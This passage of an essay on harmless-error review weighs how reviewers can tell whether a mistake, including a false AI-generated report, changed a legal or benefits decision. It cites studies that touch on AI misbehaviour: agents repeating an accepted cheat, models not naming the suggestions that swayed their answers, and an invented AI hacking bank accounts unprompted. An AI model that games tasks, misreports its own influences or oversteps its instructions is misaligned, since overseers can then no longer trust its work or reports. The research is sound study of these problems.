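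Some items are harder to classify. Suppose the claimant brought bank statements to the interview. They are in the file only because the false report prompted the interview, but their contents do not depend on the report. A reviewer judging whether the denial was correct should keep them. If she is judging what the caseworker would have done without the report, she should exclude them, because there would have been no interview. The same is true of Williams's work for Amazon, which was real, but the police would probably never have heard about it without the face search.

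If an error stopped people from collecting some evidence, removing items from the record cannot supply it. The police never asked Amazon who had been delivering to the building, although the company told The New York Times that it would have cooperated. Wetmore describes how a court refused Bruce Godschalk a DNA test because his conviction rested largely on his confession, which included details that the public did not know. The false confession thus delayed the DNA test that later cleared him.

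Reviewers can sometimes replace the evidence they exclude with a fresh assessment. A fingerprint does not change, so an examiner who knows nothing about the case can look at it again, as two examiners did for Dror and colleagues. The benefits office could run its second AI system on a corrected file. Vaid found some support for starting afresh. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. A witness's memory is harder to restore. The woman in Manhattan has now seen Williams's photograph and signed her name under it, so a second line-up cannot recover what she remembered in February.

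The method also requires knowing who had seen what. Software logs can show that a colleague opened the report, but not that he heard about it in conversation. For criminal appeals, Wetmore suggests targeted remand hearings, in which a trial court takes evidence on a narrow question. Such a hearing could establish when each witness or expert learned of the error.

The method's main drawback is that it removes good evidence along with bad. The interviewer may have read the report, ignored it, and met a claimant who really was evasive. A reviewer could discount such evidence instead of deleting it, as in the line-up calculation, but then she has to estimate how much the error swayed each author, and she usually doesn't know that.

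When an error comes early, removing everything that followed from it can leave a reviewer with almost no evidence. The face search brought Williams to the detectives' attention, so without it only a description and a video of a different man remain. For him that is the right result. But if a wrong match had happened to lead police to a guilty man, the same method could remove nearly all the evidence against him, including a truthful confession. With so little left, the reviewer cannot tell whether the decision was right or whether it would have been the same without the error, and the result depends on which side has to prove its case.

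## How well people and models can tell what influenced a decision

When the file does not show how much an error influenced a decision, a reviewer can ask the decision-maker, or she can imagine the case without the error and judge what would have happened. Asking works only if people know what influenced them and say so, and imagining the case works only if the reviewer can set aside something she already knows. Psychologists have tested both abilities, mostly in studies of jurors, judges and improper confessions.

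### Jurors who denied any influence

Kassin and Sukel (1997), in *Coerced Confessions and the Jury*, had volunteers act as jurors and read the transcript of a murder trial. In some versions the defendant had confessed, under mild or heavy police pressure, and in others he had not. Jurors convicted more often when the transcript contained a confession, even when they thought the pressure had caused it, when the judge had struck it out, and when they said it had not influenced them.

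The experiment shows that some of these jurors were wrong about themselves, but not which ones. Suppose that 20 in 100 jurors convict without the confession and 50 in 100 convict with it, and that everyone who saw the confession denies it influenced them. About 30 of those denials are false. The other 70 jurors are right that the confession didn't change their verdict, but nothing a juror says shows which group they belong to.

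American courts do not let jurors testify about such things anyway, and the experiment suggests that the testimony would be worth little.

### Judges who had to ignore something

Courts assume that judges do better. In *Harris v. Rivera* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court said that judges who try cases without a jury routinely hear inadmissible evidence and are presumed to ignore it. But Learned Hand, the judge whose decision the Court later reversed in *Kotteakos*, wrote in 1932 that disregarding such evidence takes a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

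Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested the assumption with 265 sitting judges at judicial conferences. Each judge ruled on short written cases. Some received a version containing information the law told them to disregard, and the rest received the same case without it. In most of the cases, the judges first had to rule on whether the information was admissible, and the figures in the right-hand column below exclude those who admitted it.

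| What the law told judges to disregard | Rulings without it | Rulings with it |
|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| A private talk with his lawyer in which a plaintiff undermined his own claim | 56% ruled for him | 29% |
| The sexual history of a woman alleging assault | 49% convicted | 20% |
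| An injured man's old fraud convictions | Average award $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts a prosecutor had promised not to use at sentencing | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| What police found when they searched a car | 24% thought the search justified | 28% |
| A confession taken after the suspect had asked for a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

The information influenced the judges' decisions in the first six rows, though the effect of the old convictions was only marginally significant. In the last two rows there was no significant difference. Some judges foresaw that the information might influence them. Several who heard the plaintiff's talk with his lawyer wrote that they would withdraw from the case, and one drew an extra box on the form, labelled it "recuse self" and ticked it.

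Perhaps the judges could have ignored the information but chose not to because they wanted a just result. That might explain the sexual assault case, where the woman's history may have persuaded some of them that she had consented. It doesn't explain the damages awards well, because a low demand lowered the awards and a high one raised them, and it is hard to think of an idea of justice that would make a judge want both.

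Wistrich and colleagues doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains the two exceptions, since judges take attorney-client privilege seriously too. They suggest that judges may take more care with rulings that an appeal court is likely to check. They also suggest that the confession may have affected how judges saw the other evidence, and that the judges may have compensated by demanding more proof. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest influence. If hindsight had shifted the rulings on the car search by ten percentage points, a study of this size would have detected it only about one time in five.

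The settlement demand is the closest of these items to an AI tool's score because it is a single number that bears on the answer. The judges also read a reminder that they could not use it as evidence, much as the report in the Loomis case included a warning about the limits of its risk scores. Despite the reminder, the number shifted awards by a factor of two or more.

### Imagining the trial without the confession

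Appeal judges have a slightly different task, because they know about the error and have to work out what would have happened without it. Wallace and Kassin (2012), in *Harmless Error Analysis*, gave this task to 132 judges from three American states. Each judge read a two-page summary of a murder case. The defendant had either not confessed or had confessed under low or high pressure, and the other evidence was either weak or strong, which made six groups of about 22 judges each.

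The judges first gave a verdict on the case as they had read it. Where the other evidence was weak, 17 per cent found the defendant guilty without a confession and 69 per cent with a high-pressure one. Judges generally recognised that this confession was coerced and should not have been in evidence, but on this measure they did no better than Kassin and Sukel's jurors.

The researchers then told the judges to assume there had been no confession and asked again. This time 19 per cent would have convicted, almost exactly the rate among judges who had never seen a confession, and 91 per cent called the error prejudicial. About half of the judges had therefore changed their verdict within minutes, thereby acknowledging that the confession had decided it.

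The second result is the best experimental support for harmless-error review. Hirsch argues for automatic reversal on the assumption that judges cannot set a confession aside. The judges in this experiment could, and so could the judges in Wistrich's when they were asked to decide "based solely on the evidence admitted at trial".

The wording of the question may matter a good deal. Kassin and Sukel asked jurors whether the confession had influenced them, and many wrongly said no. Wallace and Kassin had judges decide the case a second time on different assumptions, and the judges' answers revealed the influence. The participants and materials differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a reviewer can easily act on it by asking the caseworker what she would do with a file that contains one missed appointment and no income report, instead of asking whether the report affected her.

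The match between 19 and 17 per cent is also between groups. It shows that judges as a group can estimate how often a case like this one ends in conviction without the confession, but a reviewer needs to know about one particular verdict. The groups were also small, with about 22 judges each, so 17 per cent is roughly four people and the experiment would miss any modest influence the confession still had.

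### From two pages to an appeal

A judge can remove the confession from a two-page summary without changing the other facts, but in a real record it may have contaminated other evidence. The judges in the experiment also predicted their own verdicts, whereas an appeal judge has to predict the verdict of twelve jurors or, on Scalia's view, explain the one they gave.

An appeal judge also starts from a guilty verdict, whereas the defendant in the summary had not yet been convicted. Reversing the verdict means a new trial and perhaps the release of someone the judge believes is a murderer. *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error* (2015) lists the likely distortions as confirmation bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, and "mental contamination" by the error.

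The prompt may be the largest difference between the experiment and a real appeal. The researchers told each judge exactly what to assume and then asked for a verdict. No one makes an appeal judge go through those steps. She may instead notice how much other evidence there is and conclude that the defendant is guilty, as Harry Edwards admitted he and his colleagues tended to do. The experiment shows that judges can reason from the stated assumptions when prompted, but not how often they do so in real appeals.

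Real courts find prejudice much less often than 91 per cent of the time. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count of only 30 federal verdicts reversed for evidentiary error in 1990, a year with about 20,000 trials. The comparison proves little by itself, because many trials have no serious error, many losers never appeal, and the confession obviously mattered in Wallace and Kassin's weak case. The DNA exonerations are more troubling. Wetmore points out that very few of Garrett's 200 innocent prisoners claimed on appeal that they were innocent. Many complained about evidence and procedure instead, so their appeals depended on how well judges could tell whether an error had affected the verdict.

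Anyone reviewing an AI contribution could use the prompt with little effort. For example, a benefits office can give its reviewer the file without the false report, require her to write down a decision, and only then show her the original denial.

### Knowing how it ended

Hiding the denial matters because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once we know it happened. According to Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), research suggests that people cannot ignore a known outcome when they judge how likely it was, and courts nearly always judge events after they happen.

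Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment that Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan published in 2016. They gave 84 German judges a criminal negligence case and told only some of them what harm had followed. Those who knew considered the harm much more foreseeable, and so more often found the defendant negligent.

According to Oeberst and Goeckenjan, thinking harder does not help, because the bias comes from thinking itself. People look for an explanation of what happened, giving weight to whatever points towards it and neglecting the rest. A reviewer who knows that the office denied the claim may therefore pass over the housing office's confirmation of the claimant's rent, because it does not help explain the denial. The denial then seems inevitable, with or without the false report.

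Other evidence is more favorable to judges. In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011) followed up the car search with three experiments on 900 American judges. Judges who knew what the police had found gave distorted estimates of how likely the search had been to turn something up, but they ruled on whether it was lawful much as other judges did.

This is reassuring about rulings on police searches but rather worrying for harmless error. A judge deciding whether a search was lawful can rely on legal rules and on habit, such as distrusting an officer who merely says he smelled drugs. A judge deciding whether a jury would have convicted anyway has to estimate a likelihood, and likelihood estimates are what hindsight distorted.

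None of these experiments asked judges whether an error had changed a decision, so the direction of the bias is partly a guess. The false report is also an explanation for the denial, and a reviewer who has just learned of it may find it so satisfying that she gives too little weight to the appointment. A technique called "consider the opposite", in which the reviewer works out how the same facts could have led to a different result, might help whichever direction the bias takes. Oeberst and Goeckenjan call it one of the most effective measures against hindsight bias, but they note a lack of studies with judges and question whether courts could make sure judges used it. For the benefits claim, the reviewer would write down the best case for a grant on the corrected file, and then the best case that the caseworker would have denied it regardless.

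### Re-asking a model

Language models can also say what influenced them, and researchers can check this for an individual answer, at least approximately. They can have the model answer the same question again without a report it was given the first time. The earlier attempt has no effect on the new one, whereas a person who has read the report cannot unread it.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, used this to measure both influence and honesty about it. They asked a model a factual question and added information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's remark that he thought the answer was X. They told the model to end its reply with a line naming any information it had relied on, or "none". Then they asked the question four more times without the added information.

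When the model had answered X, the remark counted as influential if the model gave X in at most one of the four repeats. It counted as non-influential if the model gave X in three or four, because the model would have said X anyway. The researchers excluded cases with two matches. The remark also counted as non-influential if the model's answer differed from it. They then compared the model's closing line with the result. The line could be wrong because it omitted an influential remark or because it credited one that had made no difference.

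One study tested eleven leading models on 1,708 questions that included a user's suggestion. The suggestions seldom changed the models' answers. On trivia questions, wrong suggestions did so between 0.6 and 5.9 per cent of the time. But when a suggestion had changed the answer, nine of the eleven models named it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10 per cent and GPT-6.1-sol in 17 per cent. GPT-5 mini named the suggestion in 71 per cent of those cases, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

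Suppose that, before reading such a line, a reviewer puts the chance that a suggestion changed the answer at 30 per cent. The last two columns are calculated from this invented figure and the rates that Zhou and colleagues measured, and they show how useful the line is to her.

| Model | Names the suggestion when it mattered | Names it when it did not | Chance it mattered if the model names it | Chance it mattered if the model writes "none" |
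|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 68% | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 32% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, before special training | 6% | 1% | 72% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, after special training | 68% | 10% | 74% | 13% |

An acknowledgement from Claude Opus 5.5 is fairly strong evidence of influence, but an answer of "none" lowers the reviewer's estimate only from 30 per cent to 28, so she can safely ignore it. Either answer from GPT-5 mini gives her little evidence.

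The bottom row shows the effect of a training method called CREDIT. The researchers took a model's own answers, used the repeated questions to work out whether each piece of information had mattered, corrected only the closing line, and trained the model on the corrected answers. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of how often a model names influential information and how often it leaves out the rest, so guessing scores 0.50. On the main test with users' suggestions, the scores of four small open models rose from between 0.49 and 0.80 to between 0.85 and 0.90.

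Another method taught a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, the text it writes before the answer. The model's reasoning scored 0.74 and its final answers scored 0.50, so an office that shows caseworkers only final answers would have gained nothing from this method.

In CREDIT, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong about one time in six. When two pieces of information pointed to different answers and the one from another AI prevailed, the two trained Qwen models named it in only 8 or 9 per cent of cases. Models trained only on users' suggestions got worse at crediting search results and other tools. The untrained models were also uneven across sources. When an answer key in its standing instructions had mattered, Gemini 3.1 Pro named it in 92 per cent of cases, but when a user's suggestion had mattered, it named that in only 8 per cent. A reviewer therefore cannot assume that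 a model which reports the influence of one source will report the influence of another.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using these lines only to supplement re-running the model. Even re-running finds only but-for causes, so information that merely reinforced an answer counts as having had no influence, though a court applying *Chapman* might say that it contributed.

### Cause and blame

A reviewer who has established the facts may misjudge what caused the outcome, because factors other than causation influence everyday judgments of cause. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American volunteers about an invented incident in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts. In the first version, the user had only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose the method. On scales from 0 to 100, the 50 participants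 rated the AI's causal role in the losses at 80 on average and the user's at 42.

When the user had told the AI to hack the accounts, a second group rated the user 82 and the AI 62 as causes of the losses. Their blame ratings were further apart, at 87 and 47. But their estimates of how likely the losses would have been without the user or without the AI did not differ significantly. They still named the user as the main cause, which suggests that they were partly judging fault. In written explanations of the first version, a quarter mentioned what the AI or user had intended or could foresee, and about a fifth mentioned broken norms.

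In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the human did what the AI had done before. Participants consistently rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both took the same action. Adding the AI's developer to the story lowered the user's ratings but did not change the AI's.

Hacking differs greatly from a mistaken income report, and none of the participants was reviewing a real decision. If the pattern carries over, a reviewer might judge a false report more influential when a colleague wrote it than when software did, even though the caseworker read the same words. Reviewers can partly guard against this by first asking what the caseworker would have done without the error, and considering fault afterward.

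### What the caseworker's word is worth

If the caseworker tells the reviewer that the false report made no difference, she may be sincere, as Kassin and Sukel's jurors presumably were. But many people swayed by the report would also say this, so the reviewer should give her statement only a little weight. The Loomis judge's assurance that he would have passed the same sentence without the scores has the same weakness.

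If she says the report did decide the matter, the reviewer can usually give that more weight, because people seldom volunteer that they relied on something false. An exception is when the alternative is worse for her. An official who misread the rules might prefer to blame the software, and Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that an audience would be receptive if the software had seemed to act on its own. The junior judge in Vijayawada, who said an AI tool had misled her about four precedents, was admitting carelessness but also offering an excuse.

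Her account of what she did is more trustworthy than her account of why she did it. She can say whether she had read the report before drafting the letter and whether she discussed it with anyone, and the software's log can confirm some of this. Notes she wrote at the time, before anyone complained, are better still because she did not write them to defend the denial, though they may leave out influences she never noticed.

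## Measuring an error's effect by experiment

If a reviewer trusts neither the caseworker's account nor her own guess about what the caseworker would have decided without the false report, she can have other people make the decision again. She randomly assigns them to read the file with the report or without it, then compares how often each group denies the claim. This way, nobody has to ignore a report they have already read.

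D. Alex Winkelman, Christopher Robertson and three colleagues tested the effect of errors in criminal trials in *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error*. They wrote two summaries of each of three real cases, one with the error and one without, and 489 people each read one summary and voted as mock jurors. The participants did not know the purpose of the study or how the real trial had ended, so hindsight could not affect their votes.

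One of the cases was *Chapman*. Of the people who read the prosecutor's comments on the defendants' silence, 60 per cent voted guilty, against 53 per cent of those who read a version without the comments. Only about 99 people read each version, so the standard error of the gap (the typical size of a difference due to chance alone) was also about seven points. Even if the comments had no effect, roughly one such study in three would find a gap at least this wide. The researchers would have needed nearly 800 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true seven-point effect.

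The experiment on a South Carolina case, *State v. Jennings*, gave a clearer result. An expert in the case had improperly testified that the victims were truthful. Of the participants given that testimony, 50 per cent voted guilty, compared with 22 per cent of those who were not. Each group had only about 76 people, but the gap is nearly four times its standard error. Winkelman and colleagues offered the study as a "proof of concept" and noted that courts would still have to decide how much prejudice is too much.

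### From jurors to juries

Jurors talk to each other before they return a verdict, so a court cannot work out how much more likely a conviction became from a seven-point gap among jurors alone. In *Measuring Fairness*, Barry Edwards set out a way to calculate this, using surveys to represent the jurors and a mathematical model of their deliberations.

Edwards's worked example is *United States v. King*, an incest prosecution from the 1950s in which the issue was insanity. Rita Simon, a researcher on the University of Chicago's jury project, re-created the trial for people summoned for jury duty and varied the definition of insanity they heard. Under the M'Naghten rule, which broadly excuses a defendant only if he did not know what he was doing or that it was wrong, 76 per cent would have convicted. Under the Durham rule, which excuses a crime that mental illness produced, 64 per cent would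 have. Neither instruction was a mistake, but Edwards treats the stricter one as the error to show how the method works.

He starts by asking how a jury's first vote is likely to split. If 76 per cent of a large pool favour guilt, the chance that exactly nine of twelve randomly chosen jurors do is

220 × 0.76⁹ × 0.24³ = 0.257.

The powers give the chance that nine particular jurors favour guilt and the other three do not, and there are 220 ways to choose the nine. This is the binomial formula, which works for any number of guilty votes from none to twelve.

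To get from the first vote to the verdict, Edwards uses a Markov chain. This is a model of something that moves in steps between a fixed set of states, where the chance of each move depends only on the present state and not on how it got there. Here the state is the number of guilty votes. In each round, one juror on each side wavers. Each of the two opts for guilty with probability

p = 1/4 + (k − 1)/24,

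where k is the current number of guilty votes. Half the weight goes to the juror's own mind, which is evenly divided, and half to the pull of the guilty side, which grows with its size. If both waverers opt for guilty, that side gains a vote. If both opt for not guilty, it loses one, and otherwise nothing changes. The jury continues until the count reaches twelve or zero.

With ten guilty votes, for example, p is 0.625, so the next round gives eleven votes with probability 0.39, ten with probability 0.47, and nine with probability 0.14. With seven votes, p is 0.5, so a gain and a loss are equally likely, and the chance of an eventual conviction is the average of the chances from six and eight votes. Each starting count gives a similar equation, and solving them together produces the second column below.

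| Guilty votes in the first poll | Chance of conviction from there | Share of juries starting there if 76% of the pool favour guilt | Share if 64% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 12% or less | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | 28% | 3% | 14% |
| 7 | 50% | 9% | 21% |
| 8 | 72% | 18% | 23% |
| 9 | 88% | 26% | 18% |
| 10 | 96% | 24% | 10% |
| 11 | 99% | 14% | 3% |
| 12 | 100% | 4% | under 1% |

Edwards multiplies each share by the chance of conviction beside it and adds up the results. The probability of a conviction is .828 under the M'Naghten instruction and .617 under the Durham one, so a 12-point gap among jurors becomes a 21-point gap among juries. Lawyers can remove some jurors without giving a reason, but allowing for this hardly changes the gap, because lawyers are poor at guessing how people will vote.

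The chain is crude, but it fits what juries do. Edwards compared it with 2,303 deliberations by real and mock juries from 29 studies and found nearly the same relationship between first vote and verdict. He left out deadlocked juries because prosecutors can retry those cases. This omission matters for harmless error because an error that turns a deadlock into a conviction does the defendant considerable harm, which the chain does not count. In one collection of studies, six of the 17 twelve-person juries that began with ten votes for guilt never reached a verdict.

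### The same shift in a close case

The second column of the table shows why one juror's vote matters much more in some trials than in others. A seventh guilty vote raises the chance of conviction by 22 percentage points, and a twelfth raises it by less than one. In *King*, 45 per cent of juries would begin with seven or fewer guilty votes under the Durham rule, but only 14 per cent would under the M'Naghten rule.

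The table also gives figures for Edwards's earlier example of an error that raises support for guilt from 60 to 70 per cent. The probability of conviction rises from .54 to .73. When an error raises support from 90 to 100 per cent, the probability rises only from .97 to 1.

Two of the real cases that Edwards analysed also show that a shift in support can change the chance of an outcome by more or less than the shift itself. In *Lee v. Smeal*, a Pennsylvania murder case, the prosecutor's improper closing argument raised support for guilt by an estimated two points, from 66 to 68 per cent, and the chance of conviction by four points. In David Washington's case, which produced the *Strickland* test, support for a death sentence differed by more than three points between the two versions of the case, but the chance of a death sentence differed by only about one point, because about nine in ten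 respondents favoured death in either version.

### Seven trials and their appeals

Edwards surveyed people about four trials and used the same model to convert the results for the three trials in *An Empirical Method for Harmless Error*. For each of his own studies, he recruited between 761 and 917 people online, weighted their answers to match the state's population, and kept only those who would qualify for jury service. The table shows votes for guilt, except in *Porter* and *Washington*, where it shows votes for a death sentence. The second-to-last column gives the estimated effect on the jury's decision, with the margin of error where he states it.

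| Trial | Error | Votes with the error | Votes without it | Effect on the jury's decision, in points | Appeal ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* | Prosecutor's comments on silence | 60.0% | 53.0% | +15.6 | Not proved harmless |
| *Lee* | Prosecutor's use of a co-defendant's statements | 68.0% | 66.0% | +4.0 | Conviction stood |
| *Jennings* | Expert vouched for the victims | 50% | 22% | +28.6 (±17.6) | Not proved harmless |
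| *Fulminante* | Coerced confession | 46.3% | 41.4% | +8.6 (±7.3) | Not proved harmless |
| *Hopkins* | Coerced confession | 85.8% | 88.3% | −1.0 (±1.1) | Harmless |
| *Porter* | Lawyer left out evidence for mercy | 77.3% | 60.5% | +30.4 (±7.1) | Harmful |
| *Washington* | Lawyer left out evidence for mercy | 87.9% | 91.1% | −1.1 | Harmless |

To sort these into harmful and harmless, Edwards proposes a limit of ten points, because research suggests jurors think of a reasonable doubt as a chance of about one in ten. If the prosecution has the burden of proof, it must show that the whole plausible range lies below ten points, while a prisoner who has the burden must show that the whole range lies above it. Under these rules, the method agrees with the courts in all seven cases.

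The agreement with the courts is less impressive than it sounds. In *Chapman*, *Lee* and *Fulminante*, the range includes ten points, so the survey is inconclusive and the side with the burden loses. A survey of a dozen people would have been just as inconclusive and would also have matched the courts' rulings in those three cases. Edwards accepts that a larger study of *Fulminante* might support the dissenting justices, who thought the confession harmless. Only the other four cases really test the method, and it does well in them.

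Even there, the test compares the survey with the kind of ruling whose accuracy is in doubt. Courts have ruled errors harmless in cases where DNA later cleared the defendant. Survey respondents who read a summary of the same misleading evidence could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement with the court would make the method look accurate. Winkelman and colleagues offered their own agreement with the judges partly as reassurance that the method would not greatly change how often courts order new trials. That may make judges more willing to use it, but it does not show that either the judges or the respondents are right.

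Some results are also so close to the ten-point limit that they change with the method of estimation. In *King*, the smallest plausible effect is 10.02 points when Edwards uses his Markov chain, so the instruction counts as harmful. When he estimates the effect of deliberation from the observed juries instead, the smallest plausible effect is 9.4 points and the result is undecided. He presents this as an advantage of the chain, which removes one source of uncertainty. But the chain does this by treating its rules as exactly right, including the assumption that a juror's own view and the group's influence have equal weight.

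### Summaries and substitute jurors

Oreste Fulminante's case allows an unusual comparison between the estimates and the verdicts of real juries. A jury convicted him in 1985 of murdering his stepdaughter, after hearing that he had confessed to a fellow prisoner and, separately, to a woman named Donna. The Supreme Court ruled that the prison confession was coerced. Another jury heard the case without that confession and convicted him again.

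According to the survey and the chain, the chance of a conviction was only 28 per cent with the prison confession and 20 per cent without it. If both figures were right and the juries independent, two convictions in a row would happen about one time in eighteen. The comparison is not exact, because the second jury heard improper hearsay, for which Arizona's highest court later ordered a third trial. Still, the jurors in the courtroom probably found the case stronger than people who read a summary of it on a screen. Edwards says his respondents were reluctant to convict without physical evidence. If the true starting point was higher, the case lies on a different part of the curve, and the estimate of 8.6 points could be too high or too low.

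Someone also has to write the error-free summary and decide what would have happened without the error. In *Washington*, the defence lawyer had failed to call character witnesses. Calling them would have allowed the prosecution to respond with evidence of bad character, so Edwards included that evidence in the version without the error. Leaving it out would have made the lawyer's mistake look more harmful. The writer must also consider how the error affected other evidence. A summary that omits a confession but keeps the testimony of a witness influenced by that confession does not describe an error-free trial.

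Edwards's surveys have another weakness. After people voted, he told them how the other version differed and asked them to vote again, which doubled his data with little extra effort. But someone who has just read a confession and must now vote as if they hadn't is doing what judges do on appeal. The judges in Wallace and Kassin's experiment did this fairly well, so the problem may be small, but the method loses part of its main advantage over intuition.

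The larger difficulty is that the respondents are not the jurors who decided the case. Edwards rejects using the real jurors' verdicts as additional data because twelve people are too few to improve the estimate. That makes sense for measuring opinion in the jury pool, but a court applying *Chapman* has to ask what affected those twelve jurors. The survey instead estimates, with a margin of error, the effect on Justice Douglas's average jury.

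The problem is even clearer when a single caseworker decides a benefits claim. There is no deliberation to model, so the experiment would need only a survey of a few hundred caseworkers. That survey would show how caseworkers in general decide, which is a poor guide to one who usually excuses a single missed appointment.

### An average effect and a single conviction

Suppose these problems did not exist, the *King* figures were exactly right, and King's jury was like all the others in the calculation. That jury heard the stricter instruction and convicted him. The court wants to know whether the same jury would have acquitted him under the other instruction, and it cannot tell from the 21-point difference.

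The quantity it needs is the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define this as the chance that, given that the error and the outcome both occurred, the outcome would not have occurred without the error. In the notation used earlier, with Y = 1 now standing for a conviction, it is

PN = P(Y(no error) = 0 | error, Y = 1).

The 21 points are a share of all juries, including those that would have acquitted King despite the stricter instruction. The probability of necessity concerns only juries that convicted, since nobody appeals against an acquittal.

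Imagine 1,000 juries, and imagine that we could watch each of them hear the trial both ways. With the stricter instruction 828 would convict, and without it 617 would. An experiment reveals those two totals but never both verdicts from the same jury, and very different sets of juries produce the same totals:

| What the same jury would do | Fewest convictions due to the error | Most convictions due to the error |
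|---|---|---|
| Convict either way | 617 | 445 |
| Convict only with the error | 211 | 383 |
| Convict only without the error | 0 | 172 |
| Acquit either way | 172 | 0 |

In the middle column, 211 of the 828 convictions depended on the instruction, or about 25 per cent. In the right-hand column, 383 did, or about 46 per cent. No other arrangement goes lower or higher. Writing A for the conviction rate with the error and B for the rate without it, Tian and Pearl's result is

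(A − B)/A ≤ PN ≤ (1 − B)/A,

where the lower limit is never less than zero and the upper limit never more than one. It applies when chance decides which juries get the error. A survey of ten million people would fix A and B almost perfectly and leave the range from 25 to 46 per cent as wide as it was.

The lower limit is exact if the error never helps a defendant, meaning that no jury would convict without it but acquit with it. Tian and Pearl call this condition monotonicity. There are 211 more convictions with the error than without it, so each jury that the error pushed towards acquittal must be offset by another that it pushed towards conviction. If it pushed none towards acquittal, it changed exactly 211 verdicts.

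Monotonicity, the assumption that the error never helps a defendant, can fail. In his earlier framework, Edwards gives the example of a coerced confession that makes jurors believe the police framed the defendant. One respondent in the *Hopkins* survey wrote that police who would coerce a suspect might also mishandle the DNA samples. In *Washington*, the lawyer's failure to call witnesses seems to have slightly lowered the chance of a death sentence, because it kept the bad-character evidence out. An experiment may show that monotonicity fails if the error helps defendants on average, but it cannot prove that the error never helped any of them.

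A weaker assumption still narrows the range. If a jury's verdict in one version were unrelated to its verdict in the other, 38 per cent of the convictions would have depended on the instruction, which is the acquittal rate without it. The figure could be higher only if juries that convicted under the stricter instruction were less inclined than average to convict under the looser one. That is hard to believe, since some juries are surely tougher than others whatever the judge tells them. So the true figure in *King* is probably between 25 and 38 per cent.

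For four of the other trials, Edwards gives the probability of conviction both with and without the error, and the same formula gives these limits, taking his estimates as exact:

| Trial | Conviction with the error | Conviction without it | Difference, in points | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chapman* | .576 | .420 | 15.6 | 27% to 100% |
| *Fulminante* | .282 | .196 | 8.6 | 30% to 100% |
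| *Lee* | .784 | .744 | 4.0 | 5% to 33% |
| *Hopkins* | .975 | .985 | −1.0 | 0% to 2% |

The *Fulminante* row raises a problem for the ten-point limit. If a larger survey confirmed the estimate of 8.6 points, Edwards would class the confession as tolerable, yet at least three in ten of the juries that convicted after hearing it would have acquitted without it. The difference in conviction rates looks small because most juries would not have convicted with or without the confession. Those juries are irrelevant to a man whose jury convicted him. For him, the share of convicting juries that would have acquitted, called the probability of necessity, also better answers the *Strickland* question about a different outcome.

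### Evidence about the person affected

Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, trace the distinction between the effects of causes and the causes of effects back to John Stuart Mill, who thought the effects of causes far easier to study. In their example, Ann has a headache. In a large randomised trial, 30 per cent of headaches go within half an hour with aspirin and 12 per cent without it. Those figures are all Ann needs to decide whether to take aspirin. But if she has taken it and recovered, the chance that it cured her is somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent, and the trial cannot narrow that range.

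As a rule of thumb, American courts have often treated an exposure as the probable cause of an outcome if it more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl confirm that, without bias in the data, more than doubling the risk does put the probability of necessity above one half. But Dawid and colleagues warn that this probability can also exceed one half when the risk less than doubles. In the *Chapman* estimates, the comments raised the chance of conviction by a factor of only about 1.4. A court that used doubling as its test would conclude that the comments probably made no difference, although the probability that they did could be anywhere from 27 to 100 per cent.

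All of this assumes that the person in question resembles the people in the experiment, and that how she came to be exposed reveals nothing more about her. Dawid and colleagues point out that the second condition would fail if Ann took aspirin only when she felt especially ill. Tian and Pearl use invented figures for a lawsuit over a painkiller to show how badly a reviewer can go wrong by ignoring this condition. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which gives a lower limit of only 12.5 per cent. Among patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users died.

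The trial implies that 28 of those 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug, and 28 non-users did die. Everyone who would have died without the drug was therefore a non-user, so both users who died would have lived without it. The probability of necessity is 100 per cent, even though both sets of figures may seem to favour the manufacturer.

Errors also reach some decisions more often than others. Suppose caseworkers open the AI tool's report mainly when a claim already looks doubtful. Those claims were likely to be denied anyway, so an experiment that showed the report to caseworkers for a random sample of all claims could make it seem more decisive than it was. The office would need to combine the experiment with records of which claims staff had used the tool on.

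Measuring the steps between an error and its outcome, such as how the error changes the first vote and how the first vote changes the verdict, can narrow the limits. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that the improvement can be modest even in ideal conditions. Decisions with more than two possible outcomes, such as acquittal, a lesser offence or the full charge, are no easier. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) gives an exact answer for ordered outcomes only under an assumption that no data can check, and otherwise gives limits.

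Facts about the particular decision can be much more informative. If the software shows that the caseworker sent the denial letter before she opened the false report, and nobody had told her about the report, the probability of necessity is zero, whatever a survey of other caseworkers would have found.

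## How often wrong AI advice changes human decisions

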